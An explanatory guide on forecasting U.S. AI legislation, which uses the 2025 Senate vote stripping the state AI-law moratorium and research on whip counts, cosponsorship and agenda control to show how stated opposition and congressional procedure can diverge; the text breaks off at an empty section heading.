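# Forecasting AI legislation when legislators' stated opposition and congressional procedure point different ways

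## How a provision becomes law in Congress

In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year ban on state laws regulating artificial intelligence. Weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Most large bills combine separate parts, called provisions, and any of them can change or drop out while the rest becomes law. The House, with 435 members, and the Senate, with 100, must both pass the same text before it goes to the president. At some points one person can stop a provision without a vote, and at others its supporters need a supermajority for it to proceed. A provision can therefore advance even though many legislators denounce it, or wait years for a vote even though many praise it. Forecasts of AI legislation have to account for this procedure as well as what legislators say.

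### Three questions that look like one

"Will the AI ban pass?" can mean at least three things: whether the bill becomes law, whether the ban is still in the bill at that point, or whether a particular member will vote for it. In 2025 these questions had different answers. The bill became law on July 4, after passing the Senate 51–50 and the House 218–214, according to *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, a post on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. By then the ban was no longer in it. All fifty senators who voted for the bill had just voted to strip the ban from it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the ban, voted against the bill.

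The chance that a provision in a single bill becomes law is the chance that Congress enacts the bill multiplied by the chance that the enacted bill still contains the provision. If a bill is 90% likely to pass and the provision has a 20% chance of staying in, the provision has an 18% chance of becoming law. A forecaster who considers only the bill would overestimate that chance by a factor of five. The overall chance is higher if a second bill could carry the same provision later in the year.

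How a given member will vote matters mainly when the provision gets its own vote, or when leaders are so short of votes that one member's objection could sink the whole bill. Even then, the forecaster has to consider which vote is at issue, because the same member may vote differently on the terms of debate, an amendment, ending debate and final passage. A member may sincerely attack a provision and still vote for the bill that contains it.

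### From committee to the president's desk

*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the usual stages and notes that many bills do not follow them in order.

A new bill normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. The chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting where members amend a draft and vote on it. The chair can therefore block a provision alone by doing nothing, which may leave no public record of a decision. If there is a markup, the chair usually picks the draft too, so restoring a provision the chair left out takes a majority of the committee. Sending the bill to the full chamber also takes a majority. Markups are typically open to the public. Committees rarely hold one unless they expect to approve the bill, so a forecaster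 usually learns more from the scheduling of a markup than from its result.

**The House Rules Committee.** Majority-party leaders decide which bills reach the House floor and by which of two main routes. Most bills go under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote, or 290 votes if every member votes. A provision cannot pass this way if it leads more than a third of voting members to vote against the bill.

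Contested bills go through the House Rules Committee, where the majority party has nine seats and the minority has four. For each bill, the committee writes a special rule, a resolution that sets the text, the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. A member who wants to remove a provision by a strike amendment generally needs the committee's permission to offer it, so seven committee members can decide whether the House votes on the provision separately. A special rule can also change the bill's text automatically when the House adopts the rule, which allows a provision to be added or removed without its own vote. The rule is public, but leaders mostly negotiate it in private.

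The House votes publicly on the rule, by simple majority, before it takes up the bill. Majority-party members who dislike a provision can stop it by defeating the rule if enough of them are willing to break with their leaders.

Members can also bypass House leaders with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. In November 2026 all House Democrats and four Republicans used one to force action on a second bill to release the Jeffrey Epstein files. The signatures are not votes on the bill, and the petition must wait seven legislative days before a signer can act on it (Lozano 2026, *Epstein Files Bill Gets 218 Signatures, Clearing Path to House Vote*). A discharge petition can free a bill that leaders are holding up, but it does much less for a member who wants to remove one provision from a bill that leaders are already advancing.

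On the House floor, amendments and final passage each need a simple majority, which is 218 if every member votes. The House records each member's vote electronically on many questions and decides others by voice. On final passage, members vote on the entire bill at once, so a member who objects to a single provision has to decide whether it is bad enough to justify voting against the rest.

**Senate scheduling.** The bill then needs a place on the Senate's agenda, usually after a Senate committee has considered the subject. The majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to take it up, but a single objection defeats the request. Often the leader doesn't ask because a senator has warned that he or she would object. Senators call this warning a hold, and it doesn't appear in voting records. The leader can instead make a motion to proceed, which needs only a majority to pass, but opponents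 can debate it at length first.

Statements from the leaders who schedule votes are therefore more informative than most commentary. In September 2026, with several bipartisan AI safety bills in circulation, Senate Majority Whip John Barrasso said he saw no proposal far enough along to get a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also reports that Majority Leader John Thune was unsure whether an AI bill of his own would get any traction. Both men were describing the calendar, which they helped to control, rather than announcing how they would vote.

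On most questions, Senate rules don't let a simple majority end debate, so a minority can hold up a bill indefinitely by filibustering. Ending a filibuster requires cloture: 16 senators sign a motion, the Senate normally votes on it two session days later, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must vote for it. An absence has the same effect as a vote against. After cloture, senators have up to 30 more hours to consider the bill, and then a simple majority can pass it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, most bills face this obstacle at least twice, once on the motion to proceed and once on the bill itself. Cloture votes are public, but much of the blocking happens before any vote because a majority leader has little reason to spend days on a bill that will fall short.

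The 60-vote threshold is a sensible assumption for forecasts that resolve in 2027 or 2028, even though the Senate majority changes in January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 seats and could change the rule with a simple majority by setting a new precedent, but Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, describes a party divided over whether to do so. On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish the rule. Schumer has refused to commit himself. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, expects no fight over the rule before the 2028 election, because President Trump can veto Democratic bills until January 2029 anyway. A smaller bipartisan proposal would let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority, but it needs 67 votes.

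**House–Senate negotiation.** In most cases the second chamber accepts the first one's text unchanged. When it does not, the chambers trade amended versions until one accepts the other's, or they appoint a conference committee, where a majority of the House negotiators and a majority of the Senate negotiators must each approve the compromise. Neither chamber can amend that compromise, called a conference report, so members can remove a provision from it only by rejecting the whole report. A provision that the negotiators drop can become law only as part of another bill.

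Formal conferences between the House and Senate have become rare. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) lists one conference report in each chamber for 2023, and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists none for 2024. Most bargaining over the two chambers' versions of a bill now takes place in private, and outsiders learn which provisions survived when the final text comes out.

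**Signature or veto.** The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, except in some cases when Congress has adjourned. He must sign or veto the whole bill, so a veto is a poor way to stop a small provision in a bill he badly wants. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so 34 senators can sustain a veto when all 100 vote. The Congressional Record's tallies for 2023 and 2024 show 13 vetoes and no overrides. A president's opposition mostly affects legislation earlier, when leaders are deciding what to bring up.

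### Reconciliation, must-pass bills and riders

Some bills can avoid the 60-vote threshold, and others can get over it because most senators would not dare to vote them down.

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs named committees to change spending, taxes or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees write the changes, and the Senate can debate the resulting bill for only 20 hours, so it can pass the bill by a simple majority without first invoking cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), there have been 29 such bills since 1980, of which 24 became law, presidents vetoed four, and one failed in the Senate.

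The price is a limit on content. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not belong in a budget bill. The rule has six tests. The two that matter most for AI policy catch provisions that do not change spending or revenue at all, and provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to their real purpose. The others deal with:

- provisions from outside the submitting committee's jurisdiction
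- spending increases or tax cuts when a committee has missed its target
- deficits beyond the years that the bill covers
- changes to Social Security

If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the bill loses only the offending text, sometimes a single word, and the rest proceeds. Setting the objection aside takes 60 votes.

The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the rules, reviews the draft with Senate staff beforehand, and drafters cut or rewrite provisions that would fail the tests. The tests leave room for judgment and creative drafting. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, got the AI ban past them by making it a condition on federal broadband money.

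Reconciliation makes a bill easier to pass, but it also exposes unpopular provisions to separate votes. Once the 20 hours of debate run out, senators can still offer any number of amendments, in a session known as a vote-a-rama. The amendments must be germane, but an amendment to strike a provision generally is. One senator can therefore put the whole Senate on record about a single provision, as happened when the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the ban on state AI laws.

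A must-pass bill is one that most members are unwilling to let fail. The standard examples are the bills that keep the government funded and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. These still need 60 votes in the Senate but usually get them. A rider is a provision included in a larger bill on another subject. The House requires amendments to stick to the bill's subject, though a special rule can waive that, and the Senate mostly has no such requirement. Riders appeal to their sponsors because opponents have to either accept the provision or vote against, say, military pay.

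### How often introduced bills become law

The latest complete Congress is the 118th, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025. The totals below combine the Congressional Record's figures for its two years, for bills and for joint resolutions, which can also become law.

| Stage | Number | Share of those introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 16,554 | 100% |
| Cleared committee in the chamber where they started | 1,404 | 8.5% |
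| Passed that chamber | 962 | 5.8% |
| Became law | 274 | 1.7% |

More than nine in ten bills never got out of committee, but more than a quarter of those that passed one chamber became law. Some bills skip the committee stage, so a row can include bills that are not in the row above.

That Congress passed unusually few bills. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) compares it with earlier lean Congresses that passed between 270 and a little over 310. Even 310 laws from the same number of introductions would be a rate of only 1.9%, so 2% is a reasonable starting estimate for a bill about which a forecaster knows nothing else.

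Congress can pass a bill until its two-year term ends, so inaction in the first year is weak evidence that the bill will fail. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 public laws for the first year, which leaves 240 for the second.

The 1.7% describes bill numbers, but a provision can become law without its own bill number. Members often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and since only one version has to become law, the other counts as a failure. The second chamber may also replace a bill's text with something on another topic, so that the bill's number becomes law without the original proposal. Most important, text from a bill that fails can be included in one that passes. Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress. None became law, but substantial parts of 11 were included in other bills that did.

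A provision can also fail without a vote on it when leaders drop it from a larger bill. In December 2024, House leaders proposed a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages, with riders on subjects including health care, U.S. investment in China and the site of RFK Stadium in Washington. After Donald Trump, then president-elect, opposed it, the leaders replaced it with a much shorter bill, dropping the riders without a vote on any of them. The stadium provision was also in a separate bill, H.R. 4984, which the Senate passed that same week. It became Public Law 118-274, the last of that Congress.

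## What announced opposition says about the eventual vote

For a prominent AI provision, a forecaster can usually draw on legislators' public statements as well as the 2% starting rate. A senator may have called the provision reckless, forty representatives may have signed a letter opposing it, and another legislator may have promised to vote against any bill that contains it. Most of these opponents are sincere, but some will vote for the bill anyway, usually because their party's leaders need their votes. A forecaster can partly work out in advance which ones.

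### Why members take positions

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew assumed that members of Congress care above all about re-election. He therefore expected them to spend their time on advertising (making their names familiar), credit-claiming (persuading voters that the member personally obtained some benefit), and position-taking (publicly announcing a view for the credit it brings, whether or not it affects the outcome). Paschall (2018), in *Legislative Commitment in Congress*, notes that later scholars have applied these ideas widely, to subjects ranging from roll-call votes to help for individual constituents.

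Members of Congress can benefit from taking a position even when they don't get the result they want, whereas they can't easily claim credit for a bridge that nobody built. Voters have little way of knowing what one of 535 members did behind the scenes to stop a provision, but they can see that she called it a giveaway to tech companies. She benefits as soon as she says it, and keeps most of that benefit even if the provision passes. Her statement can therefore be sincere and still predict little. It is evidence of what her voters like to hear, and probably of what she thinks, but it leaves open whether she would vote down a bill she otherwise wants in order to stop the provision.

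In *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling*, Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron (2021) studied bills that have no chance of becoming law. One of their examples is Rob Woodall, a Georgia Republican who introduced a bill to abolish the federal income tax and the Internal Revenue Service in five Congresses in a row. He did not sit on the committee that writes tax law, and the bill never advanced.

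They built a model to explain why voters would believe a message sent this way. Some legislators in it, the "zealots", badly want to change a law that the voter dislikes. The "slackers" care only about staying in office. The voter can't tell them apart, but she may notice who introduces bills. Each hopeless bill costs time, so zealots introduce just enough of them that a slacker would not find it worth the trouble to keep up. The voter then correctly concludes that anyone who makes the effort is a zealot. For the legislator, the gain in the probability of re-election is

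ζ × [2F(λρ/2) − 1]

where ζ is the chance that the voter notices, λ is how much she dislikes the current law, ρ is the chance that changing it becomes possible after the election, and F(λρ/2) is the chance that she re-elects someone she knows to be a zealot. If she re-elects a known zealot 60% of the time and notices half of such efforts, the bills raise his chances by ten points. The probability that his bill passes now appears nowhere in the formula, because the model sets it at zero.

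Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron estimated where 1,007 bills from 2007 to 2016 stood relative to existing law. Most could not have both won a majority and got past everyone with the power to block them. Members tended to sponsor these hopeless bills on topics that mattered a great deal in their districts, and members whose preferences were far from existing law sponsored more of them. The viable bills did not follow this pattern. Contrary to one prediction, members did not sponsor noticeably more hopeless bills when a real chance to change the law was approaching. The estimates depend on a statistical reconstruction of what each bill would do, so they are better at showing that hopeless bills are common than at identifying which bills are hopeless.

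Writing a bill takes at least some work, but a legislator can make a remark to a reporter in a minute, whether or not they care about the issue. By the logic of the model, the remark should therefore reveal less than a bill about how much they care.

### What it costs to go back on each kind of statement

The harder a statement is to make, the more it shows that a member cares. But how hard it would be to go back on the statement is a better guide to her vote, since leaders will be asking her to do that. The table lists signals from easiest to hardest to break.

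| Signal | What the member loses by backing down | What she can do without breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Remark to reporters | Very little, unless an opponent uses it in an ad | Vote for the bill and cite everything else in it |
| Signed letter | A little more, because the text is specific and colleagues signed it too | Vote for the bill, since most letters make a request and promise no vote |
| Cosponsorship | Colleagues' trust in her promises | Vote no if leaders change the text, or do nothing to force a vote |
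| Conditional threat ("no if this stays in") | Face, and the force of her next threat | Accept a small change and declare the condition met |
| Filed amendment | Staff work, and any doubt that she objects | Vote for the bill after the amendment fails or leaders block it |
| Vote against the party on procedure | Nothing more, because she has already angered her leaders | Return to the party on final passage |

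This order is based on a judgment about incentives. Only cosponsorship has much systematic evidence behind it, and a given threat can easily be firmer than a given amendment.

The procedural vote comes last because leaders care a great deal about it. Rule votes decide whether leaders control the floor, and by the late 1990s majority-party members were so strongly expected to vote with their leaders on rules that leaders often didn't count votes beforehand. A member who defies her party on a rule vote has shown that she will accept the consequences. A filed amendment is strong evidence of how she would vote on that amendment, but much weaker evidence of how she would vote on the bill. Filing it can even make voting for the bill easier, because she can tell voters that she tried to change it.

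Legislators who cosponsor a colleague's bill publicly promise to support it. They can also announce opposition this way. For example, a member who cosponsors a bill protecting state AI laws has come out against a federal ban on them.

Bernhard and Sulkin (2013), in *Commitment and Consequences*, treat cosponsorship as a way for members to make their promises believable. They examined every cosponsorship decision in the House from 1989 to 2005, and the members who later voted against bills they had cosponsored. If cosponsorship works this way, members should break these promises rarely and for strategic reasons, and colleagues should punish them by withholding support from their bills. Bernhard and Sulkin's findings fit this account.

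Individual bills can go very differently. On May 22, 2014, the House passed the USA Freedom Act, a bill to limit the government's bulk collection of phone records, by 303 to 121, with 76 of its 152 cosponsors voting against it. Kirkland and Harden (2016) use this vote in *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures* to introduce the problem of members who vote against bills they sponsored or cosponsored. Leaders had weakened the bill shortly before the vote, and many of its original supporters no longer thought it would limit bulk collection adequately. Members who cosponsor a bill support its text at the time, which can change before the vote.

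Sometimes the leaders' own position changes how members vote. In 2010 six Republican senators voted against a proposal they had cosponsored to create a commission on the federal deficit, after their leader, Mitch McConnell, came out against it.

Kirkland and Harden compared cosponsorships with final votes in 46 lower chambers of state legislatures. Members were most likely to abandon a bill they had cosponsored when their district and party leaders wanted different things because one was moderate and the other extreme. The effect was stronger in the majority party, and strongest where the majority had a lot of control over the agenda. In the U.S. House of 2011–2012, though, the minority Democrats were more likely to switch the more ideologically extreme their districts were, while district ideology made no difference among the majority Republicans. One Congress is a small test, but the result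 is a reason not to assume that the state finding holds in Congress.

A cosponsor can also let a bill die without technically breaking her promise to support it. In 1993 Robert Andrews, a New Jersey Democrat, and Bill Zeliff, a New Hampshire Republican, proposed the "A-to-Z" spending plan, which would have set aside floor time for members to propose cuts to any federal program and get a vote on each. Democratic leaders, who controlled the House, opposed it. More than half the House cosponsored the plan, but when its backers tried to force it to the floor in 1994 with a discharge petition, enough cosponsors refused to sign that the petition fell short of the 218 signatures it needed.

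Keith Krehbiel, in *Cosponsors and Wafflers from A to Z* (1995), concluded that members' own views on spending explained who signed the discharge petition, and that party added little. Sarah Binder, Eric Lawrence and Forrest Maltzman reexamined the same episode in *Uncovering the Hidden Effect of Party* (1999), measured members' budget preferences differently, and found that party did matter. On either account, cosponsoring was easier than signing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House* reports that of 563 petitions filed from 1931 to about the early 2000s, only 47 got enough signatures, and only two of the measures became law. A forecaster who sees 220 cosponsors on a bill that leaders oppose should check how many would sign a petition before concluding that it has a majority.

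### How members voted after telling their leaders no

The best evidence on opponents who change their minds comes from whip counts, the private polls that party leaders take of their own members before a vote. The party whip gives a question to assistant whips, who each ask a group of members and record the answers as yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no or no. The political scientist C. Lawrence Evans collected the results from the papers of former House leaders. According to his *Whip Counts*, leaders take most counts within days or hours of the decision and almost never make them public at the time.

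*Growing the Vote* (Evans 2011) gives several reasons to trust members' answers in whip counts, even though members could lie, for example by exaggerating their opposition to get a favor. Members deal with the same leaders repeatedly and acquire reputations. Leaders know the districts well and are hard to fool. They also plan their strategy around the counts, which they would hardly do if the answers were worthless. If a member says she will vote no unless she gets something, that is her position until she gets it.

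Burden and Frisby (2004), in *Preferences, Partisanship, and Whip Activity in the U.S. House of Representatives*, compared Democratic whip counts with the later votes on 16 bills in the House of 1971–1972. When members switched between the count and the vote, they moved toward the leaders' position two-thirds of the time. This figure covers only members who switched, so it is not the share of all opponents who were won over. If 30 members switch at that rate, the leaders gain 20 votes and lose 10, for a net gain of 10.

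Evans's records cover 1955 to 2002 and show how much support leaders had at the count and how much they had at the vote.

| Years and majority party | Yes or leaning yes | Undecided or no clear answer | No or leaning no | Average net gain by the vote | Gain as a share of members outside the yes column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–72, Democrats | 58% | 29% | 13% | 37 votes | about 35% |
| 1973–82, Democrats | 59% | 29% | 12% | 35 votes | about 31% |
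| 1983–94, Democrats | 69% | 23% | 8% | 28 votes | about 35% |
| 1997–2002, Republicans | 74% | 18% | 8% | 30 votes | about 52% |

The last column is an estimate from Evans's averages. From 1997 to 2002, Republican leaders began with an average of 165 supporters, or 74% of the members in the count, which leaves about 58 who had not said yes. The leaders gained a net 30 votes, equal to about half that number. The equivalent share for the Democratic majorities of earlier decades was about a third.

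This still doesn't show how many members who said no later voted yes. Of those 58 Republicans, about 18 said no or leaned no, and about 40 were undecided or gave no clear answer. The leaders could have found all 30 votes among the 40, or they could have converted all 18 and found the rest among the 40. Evans found that more members moved from opposition to support than the other way, and he describes members who repeatedly answer no, then switch at the last minute when leaders tell them the vote may depend on them. But he attributes most of the gap between count and vote to the large number of undecided members. Readers can calculate an exact rate for the "no" group on many of the older votes, because Evans published members' individual answers and the numbers of the matching roll calls in *The Data Archive*.

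There are two reasons to think the averages overstate how far members move. When a member's answer changed from one draft of a count to the next, Evans generally recorded the less committed answer, so a member who went from undecided to leaning yes still counts as undecided. He also matched counts to votes even where leaders had changed the bill in between, so some members who seem to have given in had got what they wanted. In May 1993, for example, Democratic leaders polled members on President Clinton's budget bill, then had to accept major changes to a proposed energy tax and to entitlement spending to pass it a week later.

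*Unbundling Polarization* (Canen, Kendall and Trebbi, 2018) used Evans's data for 1977 to 1986 and found that, on bills the majority party proposed, the number of members siding with the leaders rose from about 160 at the count to 218 at the vote. That is a gain of about 58, compared with Evans's average gains of 28 to 35 for the same years. Part of the difference probably comes from incomplete counts. Evans dropped any count that was missing answers from more than 60 members, because a member nobody has reached looks the same as one who is holding out, so his figures are safer to use.

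Burden and Frisby concluded that leaders press the members who are easiest to persuade. Canen and colleagues built the same idea into a model in which each member votes for the bill or current law, whichever is closer to her own position. Suppose current law is at 2 on a ten-point scale and the bill is at 8. Without pressure, members below 5 will vote no. If a whip can move a member by at most one point, he will press a member at 4.5, who will then vote yes, but not a member at 3, even though both may have told reporters that they oppose the bill.

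When a provision is part of a large bill, the line between yes and no votes depends on the whole bill. A member who detests an AI provision may still clearly favor a budget bill that cuts taxes and funds border enforcement, so party leaders wouldn't need to pressure her to vote for it.

Some members tell the whips that they would rather vote no but will vote yes if the party needs them. Evans found 94 clear cases in the completed whip counts, more than two-thirds of them under the Republican majorities of 1997–2002. Members usually make this promise too late for anyone to record it, so the true number must be higher. Representative Joe Barton of Texas, a member of the whip team, told reporters that many members undecided on the 2017 Republican health care bill would support it if leaders really needed them, according to Roll Call's *Even GOP Whip Team Undecided on Health Care* (2017).

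A member's promise to vote yes if needed only helps if the vote is close. In August 1994 the House defeated the rule for President Clinton's crime bill by 15 votes, and several members who had been willing to help if needed voted no once they could see it was going to lose. Members' votes are therefore linked, and a forecaster who treats undecided members' votes as independent will overestimate the chance of a near miss and underestimate the chance of a loss by a wide margin.

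Once House leaders have the 218 votes to pass a bill, they often let members from difficult districts vote no, which helps those members at home. An announced opponent is therefore most likely to keep her word when her vote makes no difference, and a record of voting as she said she would may show only that her leaders never needed her vote.

News stories shortly before a big vote often report that leaders don't have the votes, which is normal. Evans says in William & Mary's *Got questions about Congressional whips?*, an article on his 2018 book, that leaders almost always lack the votes when they start whipping, and he estimates that they lose 15% to 20% of the votes they whip. In his earlier tally of 1,027 whipped questions, leaders won 74% outright and another 7% after major changes to the bill. They lost 13% on the floor and withdrew 6% without a vote.

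A larger shortfall in the count tends to mean a larger one at the roll call. Across 561 counts, Evans found that each additional supporter in the count went with about 0.64 more votes at the roll call, holding majority size and period constant.

### How far the old counts apply today

A whip count records what members tell their party leaders in private, but forecasters mostly have only public statements. These could be weaker evidence than private answers, because a member may say one thing to her voters and another to the whip, or stronger evidence, because she would have to explain a reversal in public. The whip archives don't show which is true. When a public "no" conflicts with a report of a private "yes if needed", the private answer is usually the better guide to a close vote, because she gave it to the people who will be asking for her vote.

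Most of the counts also come from a House with large majorities. Democrats had close to 300 members in the late 1970s and could lose dozens of votes on a bill. Republicans won 220 seats to the Democrats' 215 in 2024, so with everyone present and Democrats united, three Republican defections were enough to defeat a bill. When the majority is that small, each holdout has more bargaining power, and leaders have more reason to press each one. The closest match in Evans's data is the Republicans of 1997–2002, who also had small majorities. For a given level of starting support and party size, their leaders finished with about eight more votes than the Democratic leaders of 1955–72, although the estimate is only marginally significant. Evans credits much of this to Tom DeLay, the Republican whip, who knew his members' districts well and had close ties to donors and interest groups.

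Even those Republicans could expect about 22 Democratic votes when the parties split. The July 2025 budget bill got none from House Democrats. A leadership with no help from the minority has to win over nearly all the opponents in its own party, so a handful of firm ones can defeat the bill. It will usually know by the whip count whether it has to make changes.

The counts also cover measures that majority leaders were trying to pass or defeat, so they are weak evidence about a provision that leaders don't care about. About half of the questions concerned whole bills or general policy, and less than a quarter concerned amendments or parts of bills. Nearly all the results are from the House. Senate leaders have fewer ways to reward or punish members, and a single senator can do more alone, so an objection in the Senate probably deserves more weight than the House figures suggest. These decades-old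 percentages are unlikely to be accurate to within a few points for a vote on AI in 2027. They are more useful for showing which way members move and that undecided members move more than opposed ones.

### When a threat works

A member who makes a conditional threat to vote no wants leaders to change the bill and hopes she won't have to carry out the threat. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia made one in 2025 over the ban on state AI laws. If leaders change the bill, the member votes yes, and a scorer who compares only her words with her vote will record a broken promise even though the threat worked.

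Matthew Green's *Legislative Hardball* (2019) studies the House Freedom Caucus, a few dozen conservative Republicans who organized in 2015 to pull their party's leaders to the right. The group was the most persistent user of such threats, promising to vote as a bloc against its own party. Green found that this tactic had mixed results, and two episodes show why.

In early 2015 many House Republicans wanted the Homeland Security funding bill to block President Obama's immigration orders, and conservatives refused to vote for a bill that didn't. Speaker John Boehner brought up a bill without that provision anyway. Most Republicans voted against it, but it passed 257–167 with the support of 75 Republicans and every Democrat.

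In March 2017 the Freedom Caucus opposed the Republican bill to replace the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare). No Democrat would vote for the bill, so Republicans could lose only 22 of their own votes. The caucus had more members than that, and leaders withdrew the bill. An amendment giving states more freedom to waive insurance rules then won over most of the conservatives but hardened opposition among moderates. On May 1 Roll Call counted 20 Republicans against. Billy Long of Missouri came out against the bill that day and Fred Upton of Michigan did so on May 2, both because they thought it left people with existing illnesses unprotected. On May 3 they met President Trump, got an extra $8 billion to help those people, and announced that they would vote yes. The House passed the bill the next day, 217–213, with 20 Republicans voting no.

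That count's total was exactly right, but individual legislators switched sides. Nearly everyone who won concessions from the leaders had enough allies to defeat the bill, could not be replaced by Democratic votes, and made a demand that leaders could meet without losing more votes than they gained. Leaders couldn't meet the demand of the moderates who held out to the end, because doing so would have driven the conservatives away again.

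When a member objects to an AI provision in a large bill, the outcome usually depends most on what leaders would lose by dropping it. Leaders who need three more votes for a budget will gladly drop a minor provision to get them, if doing so doesn't lose them other votes. A threat to vote against the bill over one provision therefore endangers that provision much more than the bill. The threat is weaker if the president or an important chair insists on keeping the provision, or if the member making the threat wants the rest of the bill so badly that nobody believes she would vote against it.

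Before giving a threat to vote no much weight, a forecaster should find out how many members have made it, whether that is more than the majority can lose, whether the other party would supply replacement votes, and whether the members have followed through on similar threats before. A threat is also more informative when the demand is exact. A member who says "I will vote no if section 5 stays in" has less room to back down than one who says "I have serious concerns about section 5", who could vote yes after a few wording changes and a call from the Speaker.

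### Early and late announcements

The timing of a statement is informative too. *The Strategic Timing of Position Taking in Congress* (1997), by Janet Box-Steffensmeier, Laura Arnold and Christopher Zorn, examines when House members announced their positions, rather than how they voted, in the 1993 fight over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. It studies how that timing depended on members' districts, interest groups, members' ideology and their place in the House.

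Members whose voters, donors and own beliefs all favor the same vote have little reason to wait, and by announcing early they can get credit for their position for months. Members whose voters, donors and beliefs conflict do better to wait until they learn how their district feels and what each side will offer. Early announcements therefore come mostly from members who were never in doubt. An early count of opponents shows how many firm opponents a measure has, but the undecided members settle the result.

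David Bonior of Michigan, the Democratic majority whip, was an early opponent of NAFTA and led the campaign against it in the House. A forecaster who relied on the prominence of the opposition would have had strong reason to expect the agreement to fail. President Clinton spent the last weeks before the vote bargaining with undecided members, offering protections for crops such as sugar and citrus, and the House approved the agreement 234–200 on November 17.

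Members near the political center are the most likely to wait before committing. Evans looked at 55 bills from 1997 to 2002 that passed the House without significant changes after the whip count. Shortly before the vote, 23% of Republicans in the ideological tenth of the House just left of its midpoint were undecided, and another 12% were against or leaning against. Among Republicans two-tenths further to the right, 11% were undecided and 3% opposed.

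If one of these members first announces her opposition in the last days before a vote, she has usually already heard her leaders' case and rejected it, so her "no" is stronger evidence than it would have been two months earlier. It is still worth checking whether she has asked for anything, because she may switch if she gets it, as Upton did a day after announcing his opposition.

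## How majority leaders control what comes to a vote

In the House, the majority party's leaders usually decide whether a bill gets a vote, so a member who opposes a provision may never have the chance to vote against it. Leaders can decline to schedule a bill that they dislike or expect to split their members. A forecaster could know how all 435 members would vote on such a bill and still wrongly predict whether it would pass. In 2024, for example, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3, but House leaders never brought it to the floor.

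### Why members let leaders set the schedule

The best-known explanation is procedural cartel theory, developed by the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), they compare the majority party to a cartel of firms because its members agree to control access to a scarce resource, time on the House floor.

Members of a party run under the same label, so voters partly judge each of them by what the party does. Any one member might still gain by joining the minority to pass a bill that most of her party opposes, or by forcing a vote that is popular in her district and embarrassing in her colleagues' districts. To prevent this, members let the Speaker, the committee chairs and the majority's members of the Rules Committee decide what comes up. The Speaker has a firm hold on the Rules Committee because House Republicans' party rules let him nominate their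 members of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Special Rules in the House of Representatives*.

In the notes on the book at Wikisum, an archive of summaries by graduate students, the arrangement resembles a law partnership. The senior partners get the powerful offices and in return owe the others a minimal duty not to use them to pass bills that most of the party opposes. Leaders can meet this duty by doing nothing, since it doesn't require them to pass what the party wants. Controlling the schedule also lets them avoid some votes on which they would have to pressure members.

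Majorities did not always have this power. In the 1880s the minority could stall the House, for example by refusing to answer the roll call, which left the chamber without a quorum. Speaker Thomas Reed ended this in 1890, and the House adopted his changes for good in 1894. He had said in 1880 that "the best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch". Cox and McCubbins examined final votes on House bills from 1877 to 1998 and estimated whether each bill would have moved policy left or right. Once Reed's rules were permanent, more than 80% of the bills in a typical Congress moved policy toward the majority party.

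### Which bills leaders block

Suppose that positions on an issue run from 0, the most liberal, to 100, the most conservative, and that each member prefers the option closer to her own position. The middle member of the House, called the floor median, is at 48, and the middle member of the majority party is at 70. If members can freely amend any bill that reaches the floor, the House will amend every bill to 48, because 48 would win a majority vote against any other position.

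Leaders acting for the majority median therefore have to compare current law with 48. If most of the party prefers current law, the leaders block the bill.

| Position of current law | Majority median's distance from current law | Her distance from a new law at 48 | What leaders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 22 | Schedule the bill |
| 60 | 10 | 22 | Block it |
| 85 | 15 | 22 | Block it |
| 95 | 25 | 22 | Schedule the bill |

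The majority party's median member, at 70, is equally far from 48 and 92, so leaders block a bill whenever current law is between those two points. In general, the blocked zone runs from the floor median, F, to 2M − F, where M is the majority median, so it is twice as wide as the gap between the two medians. If the majority median were at 54, the zone would run only from 48 to 60.

When current policy falls between 48 and 92 on the scale, a majority of the House wants to change the law but can't get a vote. An AI bill could be blocked this way without anyone in the leadership having strong views about AI. If most majority-party members prefer the current lack of federal rules to the compromise the whole House would write, leaders have reason to keep the subject off the floor, even if members of both parties say they support a bill.

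When control of a chamber changes, as it will in the Senate in January 2027, the blocked zone moves to the other side of the median. A bill that one majority has blocked for years can then get a vote even if few members have changed their minds.

The example assumes that everyone's views fall on a single scale. Legislators' views on AI do not always follow the usual division between left and right, so a forecaster may not know where the majority median is. Committee votes, cosponsor lists and letters help locate it because they show what most of the majority party thinks, even when they are weak evidence of how a particular member would vote under pressure.

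### How often each party loses

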